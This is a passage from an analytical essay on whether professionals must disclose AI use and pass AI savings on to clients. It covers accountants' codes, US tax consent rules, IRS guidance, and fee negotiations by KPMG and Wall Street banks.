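In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario* (2018), a plaintiff who had lost a slip-and-fall case faced a claim for the winner's legal costs. Justice Whitten of the Ontario Superior Court reduced the claim, objecting to the charge for legal research and remarking that AI would no doubt have greatly shortened the lawyers' preparation time. This was years before ChatGPT, and he was thinking of the research products then available. He relied on his own sense of how long the work should take.

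Judges have always relied on that sense when they review bills, so the remark was less odd than it might seem. Relying on it is risky with AI, though, because the saving varies so much with the tool, the task and the checking. A judge who has used the same products on similar research could make the assumption more safely than one who has only read about them.

*AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026) describes a Patents Court case about the budget for disclosure, the stage of an English lawsuit in which each side searches for relevant documents and hands them over. One party asked Richards J to cut the defendant's budget because AI should make disclosure cheaper. In 2026 he refused to cut it on that basis, for reasons that Lee, a barrister, considers similar to the Tenth Circuit's.

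A budget covers future work, so there are no time records to challenge. In some ways that helps the objector. The parties can usually estimate how many documents there are, and an objector could get a software company to quote a price for searching them or run a test on a few thousand. Such a quote would be much stronger evidence than a general statement about AI, and the objector could get one without access to the other side's records.

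In *Foster and Hitchens v Wargrave on Thames Housing Association*, an English court had to decide who should pay for the AI itself. Two tenants in their seventies were fighting a possession order, which would have let their landlord take back their home. They could not get legal aid or afford a lawyer. They borrowed money from a relative and paid £124 a month for twelve months, £1,488 in all, for an AI product that they used to find cases, research the law and prepare their submissions.

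The tenants won. Sweeting J held that the housing association could not use their electricity charge to recover the cost of powering communal facilities, and the association accepted that the possession order could not stand. On November 19, 2026, he allowed the tenants to recover the whole subscription from the association, but substantially reduced their claim for their own time. The association probably paid less than it would have if the tenants had hired a lawyer, since £1,488 would have bought about five hours of a lawyer's time at an illustrative £300 an hour.

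The tenants had taken out the subscription specifically for this case, so its cost was easy to attribute. A law firm that paid £124 a month for the same product and used it for thirty clients would have more trouble charging any one of them for it.

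## What accountants' codes require

Accountants' codes are strictest about client data. They control who outside the firm may see it, and sometimes require the accountant to tell the client before sharing it. They regulate how accountants do their work more loosely and, unlike lawyers' rules, set no general limit on high fees. In June 2026, however, an office of the US tax authority advised tax practitioners to pass savings from AI on to their clients, and accountants objected.

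### When American accountants must mention an outside provider

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the national organization for certified public accountants, has a code that binds its members. Many state accountant licensing boards also apply it.

In March 2004, when American firms were sending tax returns to India for preparation, two AICPA executives, Miller and Anderson, wrote that telling clients about outsourcing was at the accountant's "sole discretion." The AICPA soon changed its position. *AICPA Ethics Committee proposes outsourcing disclosure rule* describes a draft rule requiring accountants to inform clients before sharing their confidential information with an outside provider. The rule took effect in July 2005 and is now section 1.150.040 of the AICPA code.

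The section covers any organization the firm does not control, and any individual it does not employ, that helps the firm provide professional services. Those services include bookkeeping, tax returns, consulting and audits, along with the clerical work and data entry they involve. Before giving a provider confidential information, the accountant must tell the client, preferably in writing, that the firm may use outside providers. A sentence in the engagement letter is enough, and the AICPA's *Sample client disclosure language for outsourcing rules* (2013) offers wording. The accountant does not have to name the provider or mention AI.

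A client can refuse to let the accountant share its records with the provider. The accountant must then do the work without the provider or decline the engagement, so the client cannot force a particular accountant to do the work by hand.

The duty has an exception for administrative support, such as storing records, hosting software and transmitting electronic tax returns.

### Whether a cloud AI tool falls under the exception

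The buyer in the lease example also needs an accountant to work out how much debt the 40 leases add to its balance sheet. Suppose the accountant uploads the leases to a cloud AI product, which extracts the rents and end dates and calculates the liabilities. The AI company is an outside organization and receives confidential information, so the accountant must tell the client unless the AI company provides only administrative support.

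An accountant could argue that it does, because the product is hosted software. The accountant operates it and checks the results, as with a tax program that runs on another company's computers. Accountants have used such programs for years under the exception.

But hosting supports the firm, while this product does part of the job the client is paying for. The accountant would have to tell the client if an outside bookkeeping company typed the same rents from the leases into a spreadsheet, because data entry counts as help with professional services. It would be odd if the duty disappeared because the outside company used software to do the typing.

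The second argument is stronger for a product that extracts and calculates than for cloud storage that includes an AI search box. But the AICPA wrote the exception long before generative AI, and its wording allows both readings. Since the notice takes one sentence, a firm gains little by relying on the exception.

The duty also depends on information leaving the firm, so section 1.150.040 requires no notice if the accountant runs the same AI on the firm's own computers, even though the software does just as much of the work.

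Section 1.700.040 also requires the accountant either to get the client's specific consent or to have both a contract that obliges the provider to keep the information confidential and reasonable assurance that the provider has procedures to prevent leaks. The AI Lab for Accountants' study guide, *AICPA Confidentiality Rule (ET §1.700.001)*, applies the confidentiality rule to any cloud AI tool that processes client information.

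A business subscription that bars the AI company from sharing the leases or training on them could meet the contract option. A free chatbot whose terms let the company train on what users enter almost certainly could not, so the accountant would need the client's consent. Miller and Anderson warned that even with a good contract, the accountant remains responsible for a leak at the provider.

### The international rules on using a tool's output

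The international code's main provisions on AI come from IESBA's *Technology-related Revisions to the Code* (2023). Most took effect on December 15, 2024, and the changes to auditor independence apply to audits of periods beginning on or after that date. IESBA meant the revisions to cover all technologies, including future ones, so they do not single out AI.

Under paragraph R320.10, an accountant who intends to use the output of technology for a client must determine whether it is appropriate for the purpose. APESB's *Summary of proposed Technology-related Revisions to the IESBA* (2022), from Australia's standard-setter for accounting ethics, lists factors from the draft that IESBA kept in substance:

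- whether the accountant can understand the output in its context;
- whether the technology is established and effective for the purpose;
- whether someone has properly tested and evaluated a new technology;
- whether the inputs are appropriate.

These factors can lead to different conclusions within one job. A product may have a long record of extracting rents correctly but no record of judging whether a tenant will renew, and that judgment can change the size of the debt. If the buyer forgot to upload the amendments to six leases, the inputs are inadequate however good the software is.

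R320.10 does not require the accountant to tell the client about the tool. The closest duty is in paragraph R113.3, which requires accountants to explain a service's limitations where appropriate. If the software cannot read handwritten amendments and the accountant does not check them, the accountant should tell the client that the total may leave out some rent changes. That limitation no longer exists if the accountant reads the amendments personally, so the accountant need not mention it. R113.3 can therefore require an accountant to disclose a weakness in the work without requiring disclosure of AI as such.

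Subsection 114 of the code requires accountants to protect confidential information from the time they collect it until they destroy it, including when they transfer or store it. They may disclose it outside the firm only if the client authorizes the disclosure or they have a legal or professional duty or right to make it. A firm that wants to develop its own AI with client files may therefore need to ask the client first. IESBA suggests telling the client what information the firm would use, why, and who would use it. Unlike the AICPA, IESBA has no exception for hosted software, so accountants have to apply the general rule to each cloud product.

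### Fees that are too low

IESBA's main concern is that a fee may be too low, whereas the lawyers' rule is aimed at fees that are too high. Under section 330, accountants may quote whatever fee they consider appropriate, and undercutting a competitor is not in itself unethical. But a very low fee creates what the code calls a self-interest threat, because an accountant who is losing money on a job may be tempted to skimp on the work.

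For example, the accountant might cut the price of the lease calculation from $4,000 to $800, which pays for two hours at $400 an hour. If two hours are enough to check the output, the low price does not threaten quality. If a proper check takes five hours, the accountant must either work three hours unpaid or skip part of the check. IESBA's suggested remedies include adjusting the fee or the scope of the work and having another suitable person review it.

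An accountant who refuses a discount because it would lower quality should therefore be able to say which work the lower fee would not cover. AI can make a low fee less of a risk to quality by reducing the hours the job needs, as long as the estimate includes time to check the AI's output.

Audit fees get more attention because investors and lenders rely on the audit. Section 410 directs audit firms to consider the commercial reason for the fee and whether the client has put undue pressure on them to reduce it. KPMG asked its own auditor to share savings from AI. Whether such a request is undue pressure depends partly on whether the auditor can still do the work properly for the lower fee.

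The AICPA code restricts contingent fees and commissions but has no general test for whether a fee is too high. Neither code requires accountants to share savings from AI with clients.

### Consent to disclose tax return information

Federal law gives American taxpayers stronger protection than either code. Section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for tax return preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose or misuse information they receive for that work. Violators can face fines or imprisonment, according to the Connecticut Society of CPAs' *Professional liability risks related to cloud computing*. Section 6713 adds civil penalties. An employee who puts a client's wage statement into a consumer chatbot out of habit can create liability under that section without intending any harm, according to The AI Lab for Accountants' *§7216 Decision Framework, What Triggers Consent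 for AI-Assisted Tax Work*.

The Tax Adviser's *The many implications of Sec. 7216* quotes the regulation's very broad definition of disclosure, which covers making return information "known to any person in any manner." However, some disclosures need no consent, including those to colleagues who need the information for their work and to certain service providers.

Whether an AI company qualifies depends largely on an exception for disclosures to other tax return preparers in the United States. The tax law article *When Is Consent Enough* explains that a preparer, for this purpose, can be a business that provides auxiliary services connected with preparing returns, so a software company may count. But the exception does not cover substantive decisions or advice that affect how much tax the client reports owing.

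Three uses of AI on the same client's return show where the limits probably fall:

| What the accountant does | Is consent likely to be necessary? |
|---|---|
| Asks a chatbot a general question about home office deductions, with no client information | No, because the accountant discloses nothing |
| Uses a US tax software company's AI to copy figures from a wage statement into the return | Probably not, if the contract and other conditions are right |
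| Uploads the client's records to a general chatbot and asks which deductions to claim | Yes, on a cautious reading |

The middle case becomes harder if the tax software copies figures and also recommends deductions, since a recommendation looks more like substantive advice. The AI Lab for Accountants' *The Exceptions Framework (§301.7216-2)* also casts doubt on whether general-purpose AI models count as tax return preparers. As of June 2026, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had issued no guidance on how section 7216 applies to AI, according to Barmore's *AI in Tax Practice* (2026).

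Advisers therefore differ on whether preparers need a client's consent before sharing return data with an AI tool. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Circular 230 AI guidance explained* says they generally need signed consent. The hosting company Verito reports that Henry Grzes of the AICPA recommends getting consent to be safe, but notes that nobody has settled whether AI counts as software or as a third party.

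Valid consent is much more specific than the AICPA's notice about outside providers. The client must sign and date a document that identifies the preparer, the information, the recipient, the purpose and the consent's duration. The AI Lab for Accountants' *Consent* warns that permission to use "various AI tools" is not valid because it does not name the company that will receive the information. A client who signs a valid form will know which AI company is involved, which the AICPA's rule does not guarantee.

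### The IRS's advice on passing on savings

Circular 230, a set of Treasury regulations, governs tax professionals who practice before the IRS. The IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) distinguishes such practice from merely preparing returns. Section 7216 applies to a storefront preparer without a professional license who never represents anyone before the IRS, but Circular 230 generally does not.

Section 10.27 of Circular 230 forbids charging an "unconscionable fee" in any matter before the IRS. The regulation does not define the term, but lawyers ordinarily use it for a grossly excessive price, so the rule is much weaker than a ban on unreasonable fees.

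On June 24, 2026, the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, which enforces Circular 230, issued guidelines on generative AI. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reproduces them in full. The office warned that billing for time nobody spent, or double billing for AI-assisted work, may violate section 10.27, depending on facts such as the size of the overcharge and whether it recurs across clients. It advised that cost savings "should be passed on openly" and that practitioners should disclose the AI activities they performed, in general or specific terms as needed, and "fairly credit" any cost reductions to the client's account.

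The warning about unworked time fits the existing rule much better than the advice on savings. Suppose an accountant charges an agreed flat fee of $900 for a tax return that used to take three hours and now takes one. The bill is accurate, and the client pays the same as before for the same return. Few people would call that unconscionable, yet the guidelines suggest the accountant should pass some of the savings on to the client.

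The AICPA objected to the advice. In The Tax Adviser's *AICPA seeks IRS clarity on AI guidelines, CPA fees*, AICPA vice president Eva Simpson called it "overly simplistic" because it ignored the cost of licenses, governance and training. Other AICPA leaders added that accountants remain liable for returns prepared with AI and that many firms now charge by value. Mark Koziel, the chief executive, said the language was not authoritative and might be "overstepping a little bit."

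The complaint about costs may be easy to answer, because the office asked practitioners to credit only "cost reductions." If AI saves $600 of the accountant's time on the $900 return but adds $200 in software and training, the reduction is $400. The complaint about value-based fees is more serious, because a ban on unconscionable fees does not mean that every saving must go to the client.

The office has since moved toward the AICPA's position. According to The Tax Adviser, the office's director told the AICPA's 2026 National Tax Conference that the office was not suggesting that practitioners must lower fees simply because AI makes them more efficient, and that it planned further guidance. For now, passing on savings is at most a recommendation. The remark was about fees, so it did not withdraw the advice to disclose AI activities, though that advice also appears only in the discussion of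 billing.

The guidelines are firmer about checking. Practitioners must verify facts, citations and calculations before giving the work to a client or the IRS, and the office cited Deloitte's partial refund for an Australian government report as a warning. It added that relying on a system whose logic is opaque "may be unreasonable" when giving written advice. Few users can follow how a large AI model works internally, so a strict reading would rule out much of the software accountants now use. A more workable reading would require the accountant to be able to confirm the conclusion independently, by reading the law and redoing the calculation.

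The AICPA's *Introductory guidelines for responsible AI use in federal tax practice* (2026), a July note to members, emphasizes human oversight and professional judgment. According to The Tax Adviser, the IRS Advisory Council, an outside panel, wants the IRS to revisit its guidance because the existing standards predate today's AI tools. The council also asked for more guidance on protecting taxpayer information.

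### What audit regulators have added

Audit regulators have focused on whether AI produces reliable evidence. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published guidance that includes an example of an AI tool that helps auditors find unusual accounting entries and covers what auditors should document about such tools. In a review released at the same time, the FRC found that the six largest firms did not formally measure how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

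A firm that hasn't measured the effect of its AI tools will also find it hard to show a client that a lower fee would damage quality, or that its spending on them produced a better audit.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) amended its standards on using technology to analyze electronic data. The amendments cover matters such as the reliability of the data and apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) added IESBA's technology revisions to its own code in July 2025, including their general duties on confidentiality and the use of a tool's output.

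None of these measures from the FRC, the PCAOB or the ICAEW requires accountants to share savings from AI with clients. At companies listed in the United States, the board's audit committee is responsible for the auditor's pay, so it is the committee's job to ask whether the audit now takes fewer hours.

### Where accountants' duties differ from lawyers'

| Provision | What it governs | Nearest rule for lawyers |
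|---|---|---|
| AICPA 1.150.040 | Data: notice before an outside provider receives it | The ABA's guidance on outsourcing, which requires consent |
| AICPA 1.700.040 and IESBA subsection 114 | Data: confidentiality | Model Rule 1.6 |
| Section 7216 | Data: consent to disclose tax return information | Model Rule 1.6, but section 7216 also binds lawyers who prepare returns |
| IESBA R320.10 | Method: whether a tool's output is suitable | Model Rule 1.1, on competence |
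| IESBA R113.3 | Method: the limitations of the service | Part of Model Rule 1.4, on communication |
| IESBA section 330 | Price: fees too low for proper work | No direct equivalent |
| Circular 230, section 10.27 | Price: unconscionable fees in IRS matters | Model Rule 1.5, which is stricter |

The difference is largest when no data leaves the firm. If a lawyer uses AI on the firm's own computers to predict the outcome of a lawsuit, the ABA's committee expects the lawyer to tell the client. An accountant who uses AI in the same way to forecast a company's cash flow has no equally specific duty. The accountant may have to tell the client about the forecast's limitations, but after testing the software and checking the result, could reasonably conclude that AI adds none worth mentioning.

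Both professions have the same duty of honesty, so an accountant cannot bill for hours nobody worked or falsely deny using AI when a client asks. The professions differ on price. Outside tax matters, an accountant's client who thinks the price is too high can negotiate or find another accountant, but usually cannot cite an ethics rule against excessive fees.

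## Clients who demand a share of the savings

Accountants' codes do not require auditors to charge less when AI shortens an audit, so a client who wants a lower fee has to bargain for it. KPMG International bargained with its auditor in 2025, and the fee fell by about 14%. In 2026, three Wall Street banks began pressing their law firms in a similar way.

### KPMG and its own auditor

KPMG is one of the world's four largest accounting firms. Its national firms are separate partnerships, and KPMG International, based in the UK, coordinates them. KPMG International's own auditor is a competitor, Grant Thornton UK.

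According to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, a reprint of a Financial Times report, KPMG International told its auditor, Grant Thornton, that it should pass on its savings from AI, and threatened to replace the firm if the fee did not fall significantly. KPMG International's chief financial officer, Michaela Peisger, led the talks. She had been an audit partner for many years, so she knew better than most clients what an audit involves.

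KPMG International's accounts show that it paid $416,000 for its 2024 audit and $357,000 for its 2025 audit. Grant Thornton declined to discuss the negotiations, but told the Financial Times that good audits rely heavily on expert judgment and that its fees reflect the cost of both people and technology. It added that as those costs evolve, "pricing models may do the same," which could mean higher fees as well as lower ones.

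The 14% cut does not show how much AI saved. KPMG International also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton, after several years as its auditor, knew them well enough to work faster. Either could justify a lower fee without any AI. The threat to leave could also have been enough by itself, if Grant Thornton preferred a smaller profit to losing the client. The published fee would be the same whether AI saved Grant Thornton nothing or saved it $118,000 and the client got half.

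The exchange rate adds more uncertainty, because the accounts are in dollars but KPMG International would have paid in pounds. The cut in pounds would have been about 18% if the pound had risen by 5% against the dollar between the two fees, and about 10% if it had fallen by 5%. Grant Thornton's records of the hours its staff spent on each task in both years would be much better evidence of what AI saved.

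KPMG International sounded more cautious about AI savings in public, telling the Financial Times that AI can create efficiencies but also costs money to develop and run, and that it will probably affect audits most by improving their quality. KPMG's firms sell audits, and their clients could now ask for the same discount. So far, few clients seem to have obtained one. The Irish Times cites a survey by Ideagen Audit Analytics in which average audit fees rose in every European country but one.

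### What three banks asked of their law firms

In early September 2026, Kaye Wiggins and Joshua Franklin of the Financial Times reported that Wall Street banks were pushing large law firms to cut their fees because of AI. Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026) excerpts their article. HRD's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* and eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks Challenge the Billable Hour Model* (2026) give more of the terms.

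| Bank | What it wants from law firms | When |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Firms say how much AI saves them, and the bank expects a share | No date reported |
| Citigroup | Firms bidding for work explain how much they are saving with AI | Already part of its bidding; a new working model probably within a year |
| Morgan Stanley | Firms bid against each other for most outside legal work, for fixed fees or other alternatives to hourly billing | By the end of 2026 |

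The reported terms do not include a target discount. The evidence on Goldman Sachs comes from unnamed people who knew about the request, so it is weaker than the evidence on the other two banks, whose senior lawyers spoke on the record. Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, said that if AI has reduced the hours on a matter, the bank expects costs "to come down significantly per transaction." Eric Grossman, Morgan Stanley's general counsel, expects to pay less overall but is still willing to pay large sums for the best lawyers' judgment. He said firms could remain as profitable if they use AI to handle more matters.

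Goldman Sachs and Citigroup depend on the firms to report savings accurately, which may be difficult even for an honest firm. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports that the training company BARBRI interviewed ten leaders at nine firms, and almost none of the firms had a reliable way to measure what AI had changed. Morgan Stanley can avoid this problem, because a bank that receives five fixed-price bids for the same work does not need to know how many hours each firm expects to spend. But the winning firm keeps whatever it saves after the price is set, so the bank has to invite new bids regularly.

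The financial news service 9fin reported that clients of Wall Street's largest law firms had also begun seeking AI-related discounts, although the talks were at an early stage and hard to quantify. A restructuring partner told 9fin that the subject comes up in "almost every pitch I see."

Gretta Rusanow, head of advisory services for Citi's law firm business, told the Financial Times that firms had not yet generally moved away from hourly fees. She expects fixed fees for routine work and hourly fees for more complex work. In a survey by her group, almost half of large law firms said AI had already affected their pricing model, but that effect could range from a discount to a higher rate.

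Casey Newton and Alexander Dumont of Project Counsel Media, whose account eDiscovery Today relied on, were skeptical of the banks' demands. They compared asking for a discount on speculative AI savings to asking for one because lawyers had replaced typewriters with word processors. This is a fair objection to a blanket discount not tied to actual savings, but it is weaker against Citigroup, which asked for lower costs where the hours have already fallen. Clients paying by the hour should also have gained from word processors, unless their lawyers raised their rates.

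### How much of a saving reaches the price

Suppose AI lowers a firm's cost of doing a legal job, including a normal profit, from $3,000 to $1,000. How much of the $2,000 saving the firm passes on to the client depends heavily on how much competition it faces.

If many firms have the same AI and clients can easily compare them, a firm that charges more than $1,000 will lose the job to a cheaper one. The price falls from $3,000 to $1,000, so clients receive all of the savings (100% pass-through).

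If only one firm has the AI, its competitors still cannot charge less than $3,000 without losing money. That firm can win the job at $2,990 and keep almost all of the saving, at least until the others adopt the AI too. A client who asks for a discount before then may therefore have little bargaining power.

In the simplest economic model, even a monopolist, a firm with no competitors, passes on half of the saving. Suppose nobody would buy the service at $7,000, and each $100 off that price brings in one more client. Economists call this linear demand because a graph of price against the number of clients is a straight line.

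| Price | Clients | Profit when each job costs $3,000 | Profit when each job costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 10 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| $5,000 | 20 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| $4,000 | 30 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| $3,000 | 40 | $0 | $80,000 |

AI lowers the monopolist's most profitable price from $5,000 to $4,000, because each extra client now brings in more profit. This $1,000 cut passes half of the $2,000 saving on to clients.

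If *c* is the cost of a job and *P* is the price, profit is (*P* − *c*) × (7,000 − *P*) ÷ 100. Profit is highest when the price is midway between the cost and $7,000, or *P* = (7,000 + *c*) ÷ 2, so every dollar off the cost takes 50 cents off the price. The client's share would still be half if the $7,000 were any other amount, but it could differ if the demand curve had a different shape.

A monopolist whose costs fall lowers its price only because a lower price attracts more clients. A company that has just been sued needs a defense whatever it costs, and would not buy more legal work if the price fell. If only one firm could handle the case, that firm would have no reason to pass on any of the saving. Few clients are in that position, but many have only a few suitable firms to choose from and hesitate to leave one that knows their business.

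### How a higher rate can cancel fewer hours

Clients who pay by the hour gain from fewer hours only if the rate stays the same. *Exploring the Impact of AI on the Economics of Big Law* (2024) predicted that, unless firms changed their business model, the efficiency gains from AI would reach clients as lower fees per matter. The prediction did not account for how much of the lost revenue a firm could recover by raising its rates.

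To keep the bill unchanged, a firm has to raise its rate by a third if hours fall by a quarter, and double it if they fall by half. The lease review drops from ten hours to two, so its rate would have to rise from $400 to $2,000, and few clients would overlook that.

At the largest US law firms, the average rate for associates, the more junior lawyers, reached $798 an hour in 2026, up 33% from 2023, according to figures from the legal technology company Persuit that HRD reported. That implies a 2023 rate of about $600, so a job that took 100 associate hours that year would have cost about $60,000. If AI had since cut the job to 75 hours, the client would now pay $59,850 and save almost nothing.

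Firms may have raised their rates for reasons other than AI. Rates were rising long before lawyers used chatbots, and eDiscovery Today attributes part of the increase to the cost of poaching star partners from competitors. Whatever the reason, a client who negotiates only the hours can still lose the savings to a higher rate.

The average price per hour can also mislead by rising when the client is saving money. Suppose a partner at $1,500 an hour works 20 hours on a matter and associates at $798 an hour work 80, for a total of $93,840. AI then halves the associates' time. The average price per hour rises by 10%, because the partner's time is now a larger share of the work, but the bill falls by 34%. A client should therefore compare the total price of similar jobs.

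### Why large clients can bargain and individuals often cannot

Clients often cannot judge credence goods such as legal work, so sellers can take advantage of them in several ways. AI creates new ways to do each. A lawyer can overcharge by billing ten hours for a two-hour review. A lawyer can do too much by rereading 40 leases that a well-tested tool has already read reliably, or too little by selling the software's unchecked list as a full review.

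A bank's in-house lawyers can often spot all of these because they can compare bills from several firms. They can also do some of the work themselves. According to eDiscovery Today, Ford's general counsel, Steven Croley, said the company was hiring more in-house lawyers and using outside firms less where AI made that cheaper. A law firm that refuses Ford a discount may lose the work to Ford's own lawyers.

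Large clients also gain more from bargaining. A bank that buys 200 lease reviews a year at $4,000 each spends $800,000. If testing AI products and running a bidding process costs $40,000, the bank breaks even with a 5% price cut. Someone who expects to pay $4,000 for a divorce and spends $400 on a second opinion needs a 10% cut to break even, and will probably never use what they learned again.

Price competition also works less well when buyers cannot judge quality. If one divorce lawyer quotes $4,000 and another quotes $2,000, the cheaper one may be using AI well or may be planning to skip checking the work. A nervous client could reasonably choose the higher price, which gives an efficient and careful lawyer less reason to cut fees.

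Individuals are better off when the work is standard enough to have a fixed price. Flat fees made up 87.7% of invoices at firms handling traffic cases and 64% at immigration firms, according to *Reports of the Billable Hour’s Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026). People with a speeding ticket can at least compare quotes. In family law, flat fees were only 2.8% of invoices, so most people going through a divorce have to trust the lawyer's count of the hours.

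Disclosure can help these clients because they learn how much faster the work has become, which gives them a reason to get another quote. But they still have to find another lawyer to provide it.

Even corporate clients often lack this information. Everlaw's *In-House Teams Turn to GenAI for Efficiency* reports a 2025 survey in which nearly six in ten in-house legal professionals said they could not see how their outside firms used AI on their matters. A firm that volunteers the information risks being asked for a discount that a silent competitor may avoid. Citigroup addresses this by asking every bidder. Individuals cannot do that, but they might not need to if a professional rule required all lawyers to explain how AI affects the fee.

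Disclosure can also protect firms from unrealistic demands. Everlaw's *Industry Observers Predict GenAI Will Disrupt Client-Firm Relationships and Billing Models* warns that clients who know little about a firm's AI use may misjudge the savings. A client who has read that AI finishes legal research in minutes may ask for 90% off a memo, unaware that a lawyer still spent five hours reading the cases.

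### What has happened to rates and hours

Much of the data on legal prices comes from companies that sell software to lawyers. Clio sells practice management software and AI, and Everlaw sells software for litigation and investigations. Both benefit if lawyers believe AI is changing their business. Their data can still be useful, especially when it comes from billing records rather than opinions.

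Prices have risen fastest at large firms. Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributed the revenue growth to record gains in billing rates, strong demand and higher productivity. A survey of more than 800 senior finance and legal professionals by the technology company BigHand suggests this may be the last year firms can count on rate increases for financial stability, according to ABA Journal's *Firms may have to embrace changes in billing methods to succeed*.

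At smaller firms, by contrast, hourly rates mostly stayed the same. Ambrogi's figures come from 8am, which sells billing and payment software and analyzed data from more than 60,000 mostly American firms. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, rates did not change at three of the four sizes of firm it tracks, and rose by 4.3% at firms with six to ten employees. If AI cut the hours on a job at the firms whose rates did not change, their hourly clients should have received the saving, as long as the firms billed accurately.

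However, lawyers are recording more of their working day as billable. The average rose from 28% in 2016 to 39% in 2025, according to Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026), which draws on data from tens of thousands of law firms. Clio projects 42% for 2026, or about 3.4 hours of an eight-hour day. This does not show that jobs take longer, because a lawyer who finishes a lease review in two hours and then does four more for other clients at the same pace still records ten hours.

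Firms can also bill more without working more. The largest firms in the 8am data, those with at least 11 employees, recorded slightly fewer hours in 2026 but billed nearly 12% more, because they put 49% of their recorded time on invoices, up from 44%. A client who used to get some of those hours free may now pay more at the same hourly rate.

Clio also found that 64% of legal professionals at firms using AI said it had helped revenue, up from 36% in 2025. Firms using Clio's own AI earned 8.1% more per responsible lawyer than comparable firms without it, or about $1,800 a month. AI may not have caused all of that difference, because successful firms may be quicker to buy new software. Clio's *2025 Legal Trends Report* found that firms that had grown by more than 20% over four years used Clio's AI twice as much as other firms. That year's survey covered 1,702 legal professionals, including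 1,202 Clio customers, and 1,000 American adults.

Higher revenue does not prove that firms are keeping the savings either. In the monopoly example, revenue rises from $100,000 to $120,000 after AI arrives, even though each client pays 20% less, because ten more people can afford the service. Measuring pass-through would require tracking both the price of the same kind of job and its cost to the firm over several years, which none of these figures do.

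### Whether flat fees are spreading

Surveys of flat fees seem to contradict each other, partly because they count different things.

| What the source counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Invoices at 8am's mostly small firms | 15% were flat fees in the first half of 2026, down from 16% |
| Firms in the same data | 10.3% billed only flat fees, 47.7% billed only by the hour and 42% did both |
| Matters at firms in the UK and Ireland, according to Clio | 53% had fixed or flat fees and 32% had hourly fees |

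2Civility's *Future Law* cites a Clio figure that 59% of firms used flat fees, alone or alongside hourly rates, in 2024. About 52% of 8am's firms also used some flat fees in 2026, but most of those firms did not use them often, which is why the 15% figure is so much lower. The British and Irish figures, which Clio presented in Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026), suggest that flat fees can become normal in a legal market, though they do not show that AI made them so.

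Legal Futures' *General counsel see lower bills as main benefit of AI* describes a Deloitte survey in which general counsel predicted that hourly work would fall from 72% to 44% within two to three years. As buyers, they would like this to happen. The 8am data shows no such decline yet among smaller firms, whose clients have less bargaining power than Deloitte's respondents.

Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* reports that 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms had not changed their pricing in response to AI, compared with 51% of mid-market firms and 46% of the largest. These figures don't measure how many keep the savings, because a firm that leaves its hourly rate unchanged passes them on by billing fewer hours, and only a firm that leaves a flat fee unchanged keeps them.

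### Whether clients have received discounts

Everlaw and the Association of Corporate Counsel surveyed 657 in-house legal professionals in 30 countries in 2025, and 59% said they had seen no noticeable savings from their outside firms' use of AI, according to Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corp Law Depts*. Best Law Firms' *The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real* reports that, as reasons, just under half pointed to errors in AI output, which lawyers still had to review, and more than 40% said that corporate clients had not yet demanded lower prices.

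Everlaw's 2026 results are more encouraging for clients. Everlaw and Wakefield Research surveyed 300 in-house legal professionals in the United States for the *In-House Innovation Report* (2026). Pasternak (2026) reported in *New Research*, Everlaw's summary of the survey, that law firms are passing along AI savings. Some of the change since 2025 may come from a difference in respondents, since the earlier survey covered 30 countries. Clients who notice a saving also may not know what share of its gains the firm passed on.

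Clients have become better informed. In the 2026 survey, 86% of in-house teams used generative AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024. An in-house lawyer who has used AI to summarize contracts is less likely to believe that the same task took an outside firm twelve hours.

A separate Everlaw survey of more than 250 legal professionals, conducted with two legal technology associations, found a smaller effect on billing. In the survey announcement, *Generative AI Becomes the New Standard for Legal Work* (2026), 19% of respondents said AI had significantly altered billing practices, up from 11% a year earlier, and another 31% expected it to do so within a year. The announcement's subtitle says legal professionals are saving five to ten hours a week, but only 17% of respondents reported saving that much.

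Most clients are also less demanding than the banks. Thomson Reuters' *The 2000 hour problem* reports that more than 80% of senior corporate counsel do not require their law firms to use AI. Without that requirement, a firm may still do the work by hand, in which case a client paying by the hour saves nothing.

### Why firms say they should keep part of the gain

Firms first cite the cost of the tools. One law firm wanted an AI platform for a handful of lawyers, but the vendor insisted that it pay for all 110, according to Law360's *Law Firms Push Back On AI Vendors' All-Or-Nothing Pricing*. Expenses at the 200 largest US firms rose by 10.2% in a year, partly because of technology, according to Wells Fargo figures reported by Bloomberg Government. Revenue rose faster, by about 13%.

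Licenses alone probably justify only a small part of the price. If a product costs $200 a month per lawyer, a firm with 110 lawyers pays $264,000 a year, or $1.50 per billed hour if each lawyer bills 1,600 hours. Even at $1,000 a month, the cost is $7.50 an hour, less than 1% of a $798 hourly rate. The cost is more significant for a small firm that uses an expensive product on only a few matters a year. Training, security reviews and staff to run the tools can also cost far more than the licenses.

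Liability is a better argument for letting the firm keep some of the savings. A firm is responsible for a missed lease clause however quickly it did the review, and an hourly fee covers that risk through the hours billed. Suppose $40 of the lawyer's $400 rate pays for insurance and possible claims. Ten hours bring in $400 for these, but two hours bring in only $80, although a missed veto clause would cost the buyer just as much. Adding the missing $320 would raise the two-hour bill from $800 to $1,120, which is still 72% less than the $4,000 bill for ten hours.

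Checking the AI's work also takes time, and on some work it uses up most of the time saved. But a firm that bills by the hour already charges for that time, so it cannot also cite checking to justify a higher rate. Under a flat fee, the firm can fairly include the expected checking time in the price.

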